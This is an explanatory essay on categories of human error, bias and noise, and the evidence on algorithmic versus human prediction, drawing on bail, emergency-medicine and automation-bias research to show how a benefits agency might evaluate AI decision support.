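# Human error and AI decision support: designing for the mistakes people make with and without AI

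## The kinds of human error and the kinds of AI decision support

AI decision support is software that gives a person a prediction, a recommendation or a draft but leaves the final decision to them. Hospitals use it to identify patients whose condition may be worsening, and benefit agencies use it to choose which claims to examine. The usual argument for it is that people who decide alone make errors, many of them predictable. The strength of that argument depends on the kind of error, because a tool that prevents one kind may have no effect on another, and some errors become possible only once the tool is in use. Psychologists and accident investigators developed most of the vocabulary for human error decades ago, largely from aviation, industry and medicine, and it applies fairly well to AI-assisted work.

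A benefits officer is reviewing claims for housing support. When she opens a file, the screen shows the claimant's details and a recommendation to suspend payment because of probable undeclared income. She can read the bank statements, phone the claimant or ask a colleague, or she can press "accept" and move on to the next of the thirty files still waiting. Wrongly suspending a payment may put a tenant behind on the rent, while the agency loses money on any payment she should have stopped and may later demand it back. She could come to accept a wrong recommendation in at least four ways.

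### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason sorted errors by what the person meant to do. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) defined a slip as an action the person did not intend. He drew on roughly 1,000 incidents and excluded errors of decision-making and problem-solving. Reason covers both slips and these other errors in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. He asks whether the person intended to act, whether the actions went as planned and, if so, whether they achieved the goal. Actions that depart from the plan are slips, or lapses if memory failed. A mistake is a plan that was carried out as intended but was wrong for its goal.

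The officer's click was a slip if she meant to reject the recommendation but hit "accept" because a software update had swapped the two buttons. Norman calls this kind of slip, in which a habit takes over, a capture error. In his example, someone driving to the fish store ends up at home without fish, because the two routes are almost identical and the route home is the habitual one. Reason attributes about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips to such intrusions of habit, and an officer who has accepted the last forty recommendations has a strong habit of accepting. Norman also describes mode errors, in which the action would suit a different state of the system. In one experimental text editor, a user who typed the word "edit" while the program was in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript. The remedy for slips is constraint, meaning a design that makes the wrong action hard to take or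 easy to undo, such as well-separated buttons or a suspension that takes effect only after a day. Retraining the officer would add little, since she already knew what to do. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, says that training cannot eliminate slips and lapses.

Suppose she planned to ring the claimant's employer first, but a colleague interrupted her and she came back to the file believing she had made the call. This is a lapse, and a reminder helps, such as a checklist or a prompt that appears if the file contains no note of the call.

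In a mistake, the person acts as planned, but the plan is wrong. For example, the officer may read a risk score of 80 as an 80 per cent chance of undeclared income, when it means that the claim ranks above 80 per cent of all claims. Most claims at that rank may be in order. This is a rule-based mistake, in which someone misapplies a familiar rule. Reason gives the example of a family doctor who, during a flu epidemic, fails to recognise meningitis in a feverish child. Reason's other type of mistake, the knowledge-based mistake, occurs in situations so new that the person has no rule to apply. Someone who is confident but wrong needs better information or training rather than a reminder. The officer could be told how often claims with that score turn out to be valid, or taught what the score measures.

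The last possibility is that she broke a rule on purpose. Agency procedure requires her to read the bank statements before accepting a recommendation, but she did not open them because her target is forty files a day and the recommendations are usually right. HSE describes such violations as intentional but usually well-meaning. Reason (1995), in *Understanding adverse events*, treats errors as problems of information handling and violations as problems of motivation. This explains why a clearer screen will not help an officer who has stopped reading it, and why her incentives have to change. HSA's *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, guidance from the Irish workplace safety regulator, recommends closer supervision but also removing reasons to cut corners, such as unrealistic workloads and unnecessary rules.

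| What happened | Example | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Presses "accept" while meaning to reject | Constraint in the design |
| Lapse | Forgets the planned telephone call | Reminder |
| Mistake | Misreads what the score means | Better information or training |
| Violation | Skips the bank statements to meet a target | Changed incentives |

The system's log would show the same click in all four cases, so an agency has to find out what the officer was trying to do before it can choose a remedy. Organisations often skip this step. PSNet's *Systems Approach* (2019), a primer from a US patient-safety service, says that slips are far more common than mistakes, but that health care has typically responded to every error with retraining or added supervision, as if all were mistakes. Official advice on discipline differs. NOPSEMA's *Human factors*, from the Australian offshore safety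 regulator, calls disciplinary action an inappropriate response to mistakes because nobody makes them on purpose, whereas PSNet allows for it when disruptive or unprofessional behaviour led to the mistake. They may disagree partly because they draw the line between a mistake and a violation differently, and HSE acknowledges that some errors do not fit a single category.

An AI recommendation supplies information, so it mainly helps with mistakes. An alert can also serve as a reminder. Neither does much to stop someone from pressing the wrong button. A recommendation that is usually right also gives a busy officer a new reason not to read the file.

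### Latent conditions

Reason (2000), in *Human error*, separates active failures, the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the patient or system, from latent conditions, which he compares to pathogens resident in a body. Latent conditions come from decisions, not necessarily bad ones, made by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers. They can make front-line errors more likely, through time pressure, short staffing or inadequate equipment. They can also leave lasting gaps in the defences that should catch an error, such as an alarm that nobody trusts. Reason pictures these defences as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes open, shut and move, and harm usually requires the holes in many slices to line up.

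A surgical case in PSNet's primer shows the two levels together. A 65-year-old woman went to a well-regarded American hospital to have a finger tendon freed, and the surgeon performed a carpal tunnel release instead. The primer classes his error as a slip, made after a consultation on another patient and the previous patient's distress had distracted him. But hers was the last of his six scheduled procedures, and delays had changed the operating team. She spoke only Spanish and the hospital had no interpreter available, so only the surgeon talked to her, and the team never held its formal time-out, the pause in which staff confirm the patient and the procedure. The nurses had to turn away from the patient to see their monitors, which made it harder for them to notice the wrong operation.

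Similar latent conditions can exist in the benefits office. The developers may have trained the model before a change in the income rules, a manager may have set the threshold for suspensions with a savings target in mind, and the screen may omit the date of the income data. Such conditions can defeat both the model and its human reviewer. If the same out-of-date income record feeds the recommendation and the file that the officer reads to check it, the officer can miss the error that produced the recommendation. Reason points out that the specific forms of active failures are hard to foresee, but organisations can identify and remedy latent conditions before anything goes wrong. That makes latent conditions the obvious thing for a buyer or regulator to inspect before a system goes live.

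### The objection from hindsight

Some safety researchers distrust the term "human error" itself. Woods and Cook's *Perspectives on Human Error* begins with Kinnebrook, an astronomer's assistant whose superior, Maskelyne, dismissed him in 1796 because their observations did not match. Another astronomer, Bessel, studied the case and found that observers in general differed widely. The method of the day required them to combine what they heard from a pendulum clock with what they saw against hairlines in a telescope, and dismissing Kinnebrook did not make that task any easier. Dekker's chapter *The New View of Human Error* recounts that Paul Fitts examined 460 cases of "pilot error" in 1947 and found that in a large share of them, pilots had confused the flap and landing-gear handles. Better cockpit design could address that confusion in a way that attributing it to pilot error could not.

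Woods and Cook argue that "human error" is often a judgment made after the event, using information the person did not have at the time. People who know that a case ended badly judge the same decision more harshly (outcome bias) and overestimate how foreseeable the ending was (hindsight bias). Warning them does not remove either bias. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, go further and call the attribution of error a social and psychological process rather than an objective, technical one.

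The objection is especially strong for decisions about probabilities. Reason's test for a mistake is whether the action achieved its goal, but a sound decision under uncertainty sometimes fails to. An officer who pays a claim with a one-in-twenty chance of being improper has not made a mistake just because that claim turns out to be improper. A fairer test is whether the decision was reasonable given what she could see and the time she had. An agency can apply that test only if it records what was on her screen.

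Error is still real, and Woods and Cook themselves hold that researchers can often predict the kinds of error people will make, though not their timing or number. Simply moving the blame from operators to designers and managers doesn't help either. *Behind Human Error* opens with a parable in which the designers and managers who are blamed reply that their critics also have the benefit of hindsight, and Woods and colleagues do not dispute this.

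The accident researcher Dekker describes an "old view" of human error, in which the system is basically safe and unreliable people are the main threat to it. The remedies on this view are selection, procedures, training, discipline and automation. An agency that buys an AI model to protect itself from erratic officers is acting on the old view, but the model will be used in an office with the same workload, records and targets that produced the errors.

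### Bias, noise, misses and false alarms

Norman's and Reason's categories explain single errors. To compare a group of officers with a model, an agency also has to describe the pattern of errors across many decisions. Bias is error that runs in one direction on average, as when an office as a whole overestimates the income of self-employed claimants. (Psychologists also use the word for habits of thought, and in public debate about AI it often means unfairness to a group.) Noise is unwanted variation between judgments that should be the same, as when two officers reach opposite decisions on identical files, or one officer decides the same file differently on Monday and on Friday. Bessel's astronomers were noisy as a group because their observations differed when they should have agreed. Bias and noise both contribute to total error, and a simple formula combines them.

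The distinction between bias and noise matters because a conventional scoring model can remove variation between officers while applying the same bias to every file. Such a model returns the same score for the same inputs. A chatbot offers less protection against noise because its answer can change with the wording of the question.

In detection tasks, errors also divide into misses, where a real problem goes unnoticed, and false alarms, where the problem reported does not exist. With a given model, lowering the threshold for flagging a claim catches more improper claims but also stops more proper ones. Many designers accept extra false alarms for the sake of safety, but Reason warns that false alarms erode operators' trust in their warning systems, and an officer who has stopped believing the alerts may miss the real ones.

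### Five forms of support and the work each leaves to the person

An alert appears only when the software detects a possible problem. The officer still decides every case and is responsible for finding any problems the software misses, but she can easily mistake the absence of an alert for a sign that nothing is wrong.

A score appears on every file and ranks or rates the claim. The officer has to decide what action to take, so she needs to know what the score measures and at what level it should change her mind. A recommendation, such as "Suspend payment", proposes the action for her. It already includes somebody's judgment about how many wrongful suspensions are acceptable to prevent one overpayment, and an officer who sees only the recommendation cannot tell what threshold that person chose. She still has to check the recommendation against the file and accept or reject it.

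With a chatbot, the officer writes the question and decides which facts to include, so she can make an error before the software produces anything. The answer is fluent prose that may contain a dozen claims, some right and some wrong, so she has to check each claim rather than accept or reject the whole answer. She also has to consider what the answer left out.

An agent carries out the steps itself. It might draft the suspension letter, change the payment record and send the letter at noon unless someone intervenes. This is a borderline case of decision support, because the officer can only veto what the agent is about to do. To do that, she has to notice the pending action, understand it and stop it in time.

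### Right and wrong advice, accepted and rejected

Advice can be right or wrong, and the person can accept or reject it.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct decision | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Error in the advice avoided |

Over-reliance is accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. Rejecting wrong advice, the lower right-hand cell, does not guarantee a good decision, because an officer who rightly rejects "suspend" may still choose the wrong alternative. The objection from hindsight also applies to the whole table, since someone can fill it in only after learning the right answer. An officer who accepted wrong advice is counted as over-relying even if she reasoned carefully and could not have known it was wrong. Over-reliance describes only what happened, and automation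 bias, the tendency to give automated output more weight than the evidence warrants, is one possible cause.

A faulty aid can lead to two further kinds of error, called commission and omission errors. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as the officer did when she suspended a valid claim. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Safety engineers use the same terms more broadly, for any wrong step and any skipped step. In decision support, omission errors are harder to find afterwards because there is no advice on record to accept or reject. An agency can find commission errors by auditing the recommendations its officers accepted, but to find omission errors it has to reopen files in which the software flagged nothing.

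## Measuring people's errors and checking whether a model makes fewer

An agency that wants to know whether a model would make fewer errors than its officers has to start by measuring the errors the officers make. For numerical judgments, such as an estimate of someone's income, the usual yardstick is mean squared error. An analyst subtracts the true value from each judgment, squares the differences and averages them. The result divides exactly into bias and noise:

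mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose a claimant earns £1,000 a month, and two officers estimate her income at £1,030 and £990. Their errors are +£30 and −£10, so the bias is +£10. Each error is £20 away from that average, so the noise is £20. The mean squared error is 500, which is the bias squared plus the noise squared (10² + 20²).

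| | First officer's error | Second officer's error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | +30 | −10 | 500 |
| All bias removed | +20 | −20 | 400 |
| Noise halved | +20 | 0 | 200 |
| All noise removed | +10 | +10 | 100 |

A training course that eliminated these officers' tendency to overestimate would reduce the error from 500 to 400. Halving the noise instead would reduce it to 200, because noise is the larger component and squaring increases its share of the total. Averaging four independent estimates of each income would halve the noise but leave the bias unchanged.

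Mean squared error can mislead when an estimate feeds a yes-or-no decision. If a claimant's income is £1,000 and the limit is £1,005, an officer who estimates £990 correctly pays the claim, while a colleague who estimates £1,030 wrongly suspends it. If the noise is removed but the bias remains, both officers estimate £1,010 and suspend the valid claim, even though the mean squared error has fallen from 500 to 100. An agency should therefore count wrongful suspensions and missed overpayments separately, especially if it is considering buying a model mainly for its consistency.

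### Noise audits

Measuring bias requires knowing the true values, which an agency may learn late or never. Noise is easier to measure, because people who judge the same file differently cannot all be right. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes the best-known measurement, from an insurance company he advised, in *Noise*, his book with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein.

The company wrote realistic, routine cases about insuring financial firms against fraud. About 50 specialists read the cases and put a dollar value on each, according to Kahneman's account in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem Noise* gives the number as 48 and the year as 2015. Kahneman also asked the company's executives how much they expected two randomly chosen underwriters to differ. To measure the actual gap, he divided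 the difference between two premiums by their average. For example, premiums of $8,000 and $14,000 differ by $6,000 and average $11,000, so the gap is about 55 per cent.

The insurance company's executives expected their employees' judgments to differ by about 10 per cent, Kahneman told Contagious. The median gap was actually 55 per cent between underwriters and 43 per cent between claims adjusters who valued identical claims, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much expert judgments vary, the median answer was also 10 per cent.

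A benefits agency could run the same audit by giving identical copies of ordinary files to a group of officers and asking each to decide alone. Managers would write down how much disagreement they expected before seeing the results, since otherwise they could easily say afterwards that they had always known. For yes-or-no decisions, the agency would count how often two randomly chosen officers disagree. It could also include a few files twice, some weeks apart and with the names changed. A McKinsey Quarterly interview about the book *Noise* points out that one person may answer the same problem differently if they do not recognise it, and an audit that shows each file only once misses this.

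An audit of this kind does not show who is right, since fifty underwriters who agree may all be charging too little. Officers who know they are taking part in an exercise may also read more carefully than they would with thirty files waiting, so the audit may understate the noise in their daily work. Some of the variation may also reflect disagreement about values. In a study reported in Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, judges' sentences averaged seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. Part of that gap may come from different views of what punishment is for, which no forecast of reoffending could settle.

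### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert mentally weighs information about a person, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed formula combines that information. He found that the formulas generally did as well as the experts or better. In 2000 Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 later comparisons. The formulas were more accurate on average, though many comparisons were close to a tie, and the experts did clearly better in only a small minority.

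Formulas usually outperform clinicians by a modest margin. In the median study, formulas are right 73 per cent of the time and clinicians 68 per cent, according to Sunstein, as quoted by Conversable Economist. Five more correct answers in every hundred is a large gain for an agency that decides a million claims a year, but an individual claimant would hardly notice it. Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *In Praise of Computation*, attribute the advantage to formulas being free of noise and often free of cognitive biases.

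Meehl also described a case where the expert should overrule the formula. A formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that the professor has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula because the injury is certain, obviously affects the prediction, and is too rare for the formula to have learned about it from past data. A benefits officer has a broken-leg case if the "undeclared income" turns out to be a refund that the agency itself paid to the claimant last week. A claimant who sounds nervous on the telephone is not a broken-leg case, though an officer may feel just as sure about it. Some people seem to have useful knowledge that the formula lacks. In the bail research that Sunstein cites, an algorithm outperformed 90 per cent of judges, but the best 10 per cent outperformed the algorithm.

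### Outcomes that nobody sees

To tell whether a person or a model predicts better, a researcher has to know the outcome, but often the decision itself prevents anyone from observing it. If a judge jails a defendant before trial, no one learns whether he would have come back to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome a model learns from.

The problem affects both the training and the testing of a model. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such records learns how likely an outcome is among the people whom an earlier decision-maker selected, not among everyone. If a benefits agency has investigated only claims from self-employed people, its records contain almost no proven fraud by anyone else, and a model may learn that everyone else is honest.

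People learn from the same lopsided record. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* notes that when a decision is too harsh, the mistake is impossible to observe, which may push decision-makers towards harshness. A judge hears when a defendant she released commits a crime, but she never learns whether one she jailed would have caused no trouble.

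### The bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with New York City judges who were deciding whether to release defendants or jail them before trial. The algorithm predicted what a defendant would do if released, using data available at the hearing, such as the current charge and the criminal record.

One of their results doesn't require guessing missing outcomes. Judges released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 per cent. Of those released, 56.3 per cent failed to appear in court and 62.7 per cent were rearrested before their case ended. The judges may have had good reasons for releasing them, but the defendants were not low-risk.

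Another comparison uses differences in how lenient judges are. Cases reach judges more or less by chance, so a lenient judge and a strict one see similar defendants. Suppose that out of every 100 defendants, the lenient judge releases 80 and the strict judge 70. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 80 and remove the ten the algorithm rates riskiest, as if it had jailed them. They can then compare how the remaining 70 and the strict judge's 70 behaved after release, using only recorded outcomes.

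The strict judges did not concentrate their extra jailing on the riskiest people. If they had, they could have achieved a 75.8 per cent larger reduction in crime with the same number in jail, or the same reduction while jailing only 48.2 per cent as many people.

The most widely quoted figures come from having the algorithm rank all defendants from scratch. Crime could fall by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the number jailed, or jailing could fall by up to 41.9 per cent with no rise in crime. These figures are less certain because the algorithm would release some people whom the judges had jailed, and the researchers had to assume that they would behave like similar defendants whom judges released. The comparison between lenient and strict judges avoids this assumption, but it shows only what happens when an algorithm jails more of the people a lenient judge released, and it provides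 no evidence about people whom every judge jails.

Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, has made this study central to his case for algorithms. In *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms*, a lecture published on the Blog of the APA in 2023, he calls one pattern in the judges' errors "current offence bias". They treated high-risk defendants as low-risk if the present charge was minor, and low-risk defendants as high-risk if it was serious. He adds "mugshot bias" from separate work by Ludwig and Mullainathan, who found that a defendant's photograph helped predict the judge's decision even after they controlled for race, skin colour and demographics. Judges were more likely to release people who looked well-groomed and people with wide or puffy faces.

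There is less evidence for current offence bias than the name suggests. Sunstein himself says that Kleinberg and colleagues gave the pattern only two brief sentences. Calling it a bias also assumes that the algorithm weights the charge correctly, which is fair for predicting flight but not for every purpose a judge might have. For instance, a judge may think a serious charge calls for more caution because the harm would be greater if the defendant reoffended.

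In *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019), Sunstein also uses the study to answer the worry that algorithms discriminate. He reports that the algorithm, which did not use race, would jail black and Hispanic defendants at about the same rate as the judges did if the overall jailing rate stayed the same. If officials instead set it to keep crime at its existing level, it would jail 40.8 per cent fewer black and 44.6 per cent fewer Hispanic defendants. The results for these groups can therefore differ greatly depending on which goal officials choose.

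### The heart-attack study

Doctors in an emergency department must make a similar prediction when a patient arrives with chest pain or nausea. A blocked coronary artery can kill, but the definitive test is invasive and costs tens of thousands of dollars. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 emergency visits to a highly ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered a stress test or the invasive test after 2.9 per cent of visits. Of the patients they tested, 14.6 per cent later had a stent or bypass surgery.

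Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model on 16,405 pieces of information available at the start of a visit, then examined its predictions for patients whose records it had not been trained on. The tests that doctors ordered for these patients had found 266 positives. The model's predictions implied that testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had left untested would find 2,738 more, which the researchers considered implausible. The doctors had also been using heart tracings (ECGs), which the model lacked. When the researchers added the tracings, the predicted risk fell for 97.5 per cent of the patients who had them and for all the highest-risk untested ones.

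The researchers used the model only to pick out groups of patients in whom doctors might have erred, then checked for errors using the patients' later health outcomes. Doctors were over-testing a group if the tests rarely led to treatment, and under-testing if they left a group untested and many of its members then had heart trouble. The method can work even with a poor model, because the model may miss some mistakes but cannot create bad outcomes where there were none.

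The first error was over-testing. The average test cost $89,714 for each year of life it saved, which looks acceptable by American standards. But the cost was $1,352,466 in the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, compared with $46,017 in the highest-risk fifth. About 62 per cent of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved.

Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested. In the two highest of ten risk bands, 8.26 per cent of untested patients had a major cardiac event or died within 30 days. Under common clinical rules, doctors should consider a test when that risk reaches 2 per cent. To check whether the doctors had recognised the danger but thought these patients too frail for treatment, Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked only at patients who had not even had an ECG. Doctors order an ECG on the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. In the highest-risk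 group the rate was still 4.3 per cent, so it seems that the doctors had not suspected a problem.

The timing of arrivals provided further evidence, because some triage shifts sent more patients for testing than others and patients met one shift or another largely by chance. Arriving on a high-testing shift had no significant effect on health across all patients, but among the highest-risk patients it reduced deaths over the following year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third.

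This is strong evidence that doctors under-test, but the extent is uncertain. Depending on the assumptions, the number of untested patients who should have had a test is between 15.6 and 99.5 per cent of the number tested. Comparing shifts also cannot show what would happen to patients whom no shift would test. The researchers found both kinds of error again in 4.4 million visits by Medicare patients (mostly Americans over 65), though those insurance records lacked ECGs and shift information.

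Mullainathan and Obermeyer then looked for the causes of the doctors' errors. The model that best predicted whom doctors tested used 49 variables, while the best model of the same type for predicting actual risk used 224. This suggests that the doctors' judgments were too simple, whereas older research on clinical prediction had suggested that experts make their judgments too complicated. Doctors also gave too much weight to conspicuous signs. At the same predicted risk, a patient with chest pain was 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than one without it. Doctors gave too little weight to past laboratory results and vital signs.

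Sunstein (2023), in *The Use of Algorithms in Society*, calls these patterns "current symptom bias" and "demographic bias". Demographics had a smaller effect than symptoms. Doctors tested women and older patients somewhat more than their risk justified, and Hispanic patients somewhat less. Mullainathan and Obermeyer describe their evidence on causes as suggestive, because a symptom may be linked to something the doctor can see that is missing from the model's data.

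Telling doctors to test less would not have fixed these errors. On low-testing shifts, doctors tested 0.4 per cent of the lowest-risk patients, compared with 3.0 per cent on high-testing shifts, but they also tested only 5.8 per cent of the highest-risk patients, compared with 32.3 per cent. In the researchers' simulation of better-targeted testing, the total number of tests fell by 47 per cent, and 29 per cent of the remaining tests went to patients whom doctors currently leave untested. Similarly, if a benefits office manager responds to wrongful suspensions by telling staff to suspend fewer claims, they could easily make fewer justified suspensions too.

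### Private information and the choice of target

Both studies could use natural variation between judges or shifts, and in the hospital, researchers could also observe outcomes for untested patients. Many agencies have neither this variation nor outcomes for the cases they didn't select. If past decision-makers acted on information missing from the records, the data may be consistent with a wide range of answers about how well a model would perform. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) therefore shows how to calculate upper and lower bounds on a model's performance instead of a single figure.

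More recent statistical work has not removed the difficulty. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only partial answers when a judge sees information missing from the recorded data, and only for particular ways of counting errors. To get a single answer, it must assume that the recorded data capture everything relevant to both the decision and the outcome. A buyer who receives a single accuracy figure from a vendor should ask whether the figure depends on that assumption.

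*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes another approach, in which researchers fill in missing outcomes where many decision-makers agree. If nearly all of them would reject an applicant, the researchers record a bad outcome. This is reasonable if the experts are right for different reasons, but if they share a bias, the method records that bias as fact. The paper also mentions systems that make some decisions partly to learn the outcome. A benefits agency can do this cheaply by investigating a random sample of unflagged claims. Courts have much less freedom, since few people would accept releasing dangerous defendants at random to collect data.

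Even perfect prediction would not show whether a decision does any good. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that many arguments about cash bail concern its effect on the individual, such as whether it punishes the poor or improves how defendants behave. Predicting who will miss court does not settle those arguments. Some defendants may miss court because they have no transport, and a lift or a text message might help them more than jail would.

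The agency also has to decide what the model should predict. *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, a presentation of Obermeyer and Mullainathan's study, raises the question of which variable in the data should stand for a heart attack, such as a blood marker or a change on the ECG. The study used treatment after a test, on the reasoning that a cardiologist would not order an emergency invasive test without intending to treat any blockage it found. Some of that treatment may be unnecessary, but this would make tests look more useful than they are, so it would tend to hide over-testing.

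Some flawed targets err in a less convenient direction. An arrest, for example, depends on where the police patrol as well as on what a person did. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, accepts that discrimination may have affected what an algorithm predicts, but still thinks a properly constructed algorithm can reduce discrimination. Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out*, argues that the usual remedies of removing inputs linked to race, equalising predictions between groups or giving up algorithms altogether are at best superficial, because any prediction from an unequal past, including a judge's, carries the inequality forward.

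The benefits office might define an improper claim as one that an officer suspended, one that the claimant repaid or one that a tribunal found improper. A model trained on suspensions learns to predict what officers do, so it could agree with them 95 per cent of the time and still repeat their mistakes.

### Predictions that no model can make well

Sunstein thinks that even with more data, algorithms may fail where outcomes depend on social interactions, context, timing, mood, concealed preferences or sudden shocks. They may also lack local knowledge that a person on the spot has, and this is the only case where people have an advantage. With a sudden shock such as a factory closure, an officer cannot foresee it any better than the software can.

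The Fragile Families Challenge set a task close to the work of a welfare agency. Its 160 teams received extensive data on children and their families from birth to age nine and tried to predict how they would be doing when the child was 15. None of the teams predicted well. For single events, such as whether the main carer had lost a job, their models were only slightly better than chance. The teams' predictions were much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so agreement between several models would have been falsely reassuring.

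Another experiment shows how chance can outweigh quality. Salganik, Dodds and Watts had about 14,000 website visitors listen to 48 unknown songs. Some chose songs without seeing what others had downloaded. The rest were divided among eight groups and could see how often their group had downloaded each song. The same song could succeed in one group and fail in another, depending largely on its first few listeners. The very best songs seldom did badly and the very worst seldom did well, but for most songs there would have been little evidence on which to base an early forecast.

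Before buying a model, an agency should therefore compare it with a simple rule as well as with its officers. If the model predicts which families will face a crisis only slightly better than a rule based on last year's income, it may outperform erratic officers more because it is consistent than because it finds patterns they miss, and the agency could get the same consistency from the rule.

### How consistent language models are

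Sunstein's argument applies most naturally to conventional scoring models, but he has since made a similar claim for AI in general. According to Harvard Law School's report of a talk on his book *Imperfect Oracle* (Sunstein, 2025), he described AI's predictive powers as noise-free. The publisher's description of the book says that AI can avoid both bias and noise. *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society* (2023) had already objected that noise can remain when measurements contain errors or systems do not always return the same answer.

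Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are systems of this kind. They usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Setting it to zero should remove the randomness, but *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) cites tests by Renze and Guven in which answers still varied because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic, differences in hardware and the way servers process requests in batches.

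The amount of variation depends heavily on the task. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), several models answered the same project management exam questions five times. Under the same instructions, each model's scores differed by at most 1.6 percentage points between runs. That is reassuring for an exam, but the total can stay steady while individual answers change in opposite directions, which matters to a claimant who cares about one answer.

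In open-ended conversation, the variation can be much larger. *EMPATH* (2026), a safety test for emotional-support chatbots, used other language models to grade the conversations. Claude Opus 4.7's score for directing people in crisis to help ranged from 2 to 10 over five runs, so one user might have received a nearly complete referral and another almost none. Five runs are too few to estimate the spread precisely, but they show that a buyer who tries a chatbot only once may badly misjudge it.

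Wording adds another source of noise. *What Is Actually Being Annotated* (2026) gave two models differently phrased classification instructions with the same meaning. The models often labelled the same material differently depending on the phrasing, and their accuracy varied widely. If every officer types her own question, this sensitivity will appear as disagreement between officers. The agency can suppress that disagreement by fixing one wording for everybody, but if the wording is poor, all the officers will receive the same errors. Comparing answers across phrasings may not expose a poor wording, since some low-accuracy prompts in the study agreed with other prompts up to 71 per cent of the time.

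An agency can audit a language model much as it audits its officers, by running identical files several times and then again with reworded instructions. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) estimates the variation from both repetition and rewording for AI agents that use software tools. An audit's results apply to the version tested, so the agency should repeat the audit whenever the supplier changes the model.

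A model can do very well on such an audit and still be useless. *Interrupting the Loop* (2026) had language models grade each passage of text five times. Claude Sonnet 5 was often perfectly consistent because it kept giving a score of zero. Claude Opus 5 used more of the scale, and its scores varied by about 0.7 either way. Opus may well have been the more informative grader despite being less consistent, but only a comparison with human readers or known answers could establish that.

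Models can also agree closely but differ in bias. When *EMPATH* compared two of its grading models, 93 per cent of their scores were within one point of each other and they ranked the chatbots identically, but one grader was consistently stricter. If an agency used a fixed pass mark, changing the grader could change who passes. Where experts disagree and there is no right answer to check against, *EMPATH* tests whether the model agrees with each expert at least as well as the experts agree with one another. That is a reasonable minimum, though a model could meet it by sharing the experts' biases.

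None of these tests compared a language model with judges or emergency doctors on real cases whose outcomes later became known. The bail and heart-attack studies made that comparison with models trained on structured records of past cases, so their results do not carry over to a chatbot that reads a case file, whether it is used to recommend decisions or to warn about them. A language model that failed a comparison with experts two years ago may also have little in common with the one now on sale. An agency that wants to use a current model will have to take closed files with reliable outcomes, remove the outcomes and any later notes that reveal them, and score both the model and its own officers on those files.

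## Anticipating when people will accept wrong advice

Even a model that makes fewer errors than an agency's officers will be wrong on some files, and the agency relies on the officers to notice. AHRQ, the US government's agency for health-care quality, notes that this assumes people review AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. Suppose a model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 files. If officers accept 40 of those 50 recommendations, they catch only ten errors, and the agency could not have foreseen this from the model's accuracy alone. Researchers have measured rates of accepting wrong advice from about a quarter to about four-fifths, depending on the people, the task and the advice.

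### The flight-simulator experiments

Psychologists first measured the problem in simulated cockpits. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a flight task that included watching a set of gauges. Some students had a computer aid that announced abnormal readings and recommended a response. These students knew the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

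The aid sometimes failed to announce a problem that the gauges showed. Students with the aid failed to respond to 41 per cent of these events (omission errors), compared with 3 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time (commission errors). This commission rate has no unaided equivalent because students without the aid had no wrong instruction to follow.

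Professional pilots also made both kinds of error. In a related simulator study, pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning that their other instruments contradicted, and many later remembered signs of fire that never appeared. An agency therefore cannot rely on asking officers afterwards whether they checked a file.

These experiments established that the effect exists, but their rates are a poor guide to how often an officer today will accept wrong advice from a chatbot. The students also had an infallible way to check the advice, which benefits officers seldom have because bank statements can be incomplete and claimants can misremember.

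### Complacency and automation bias

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed this research alongside older work on operators who supervise automatic systems. Complacency means checking an automated system too little. It concerns where people direct their attention, and it can last for months without harm if the system happens to be right. Automation bias shows in the decision itself, as an omission or commission error. An officer who accepts thirty correct recommendations without opening the bank statements may be complacent, but she has made no wrong decision. If she accepts the thirty-first the same way and it is wrong, she makes an error.

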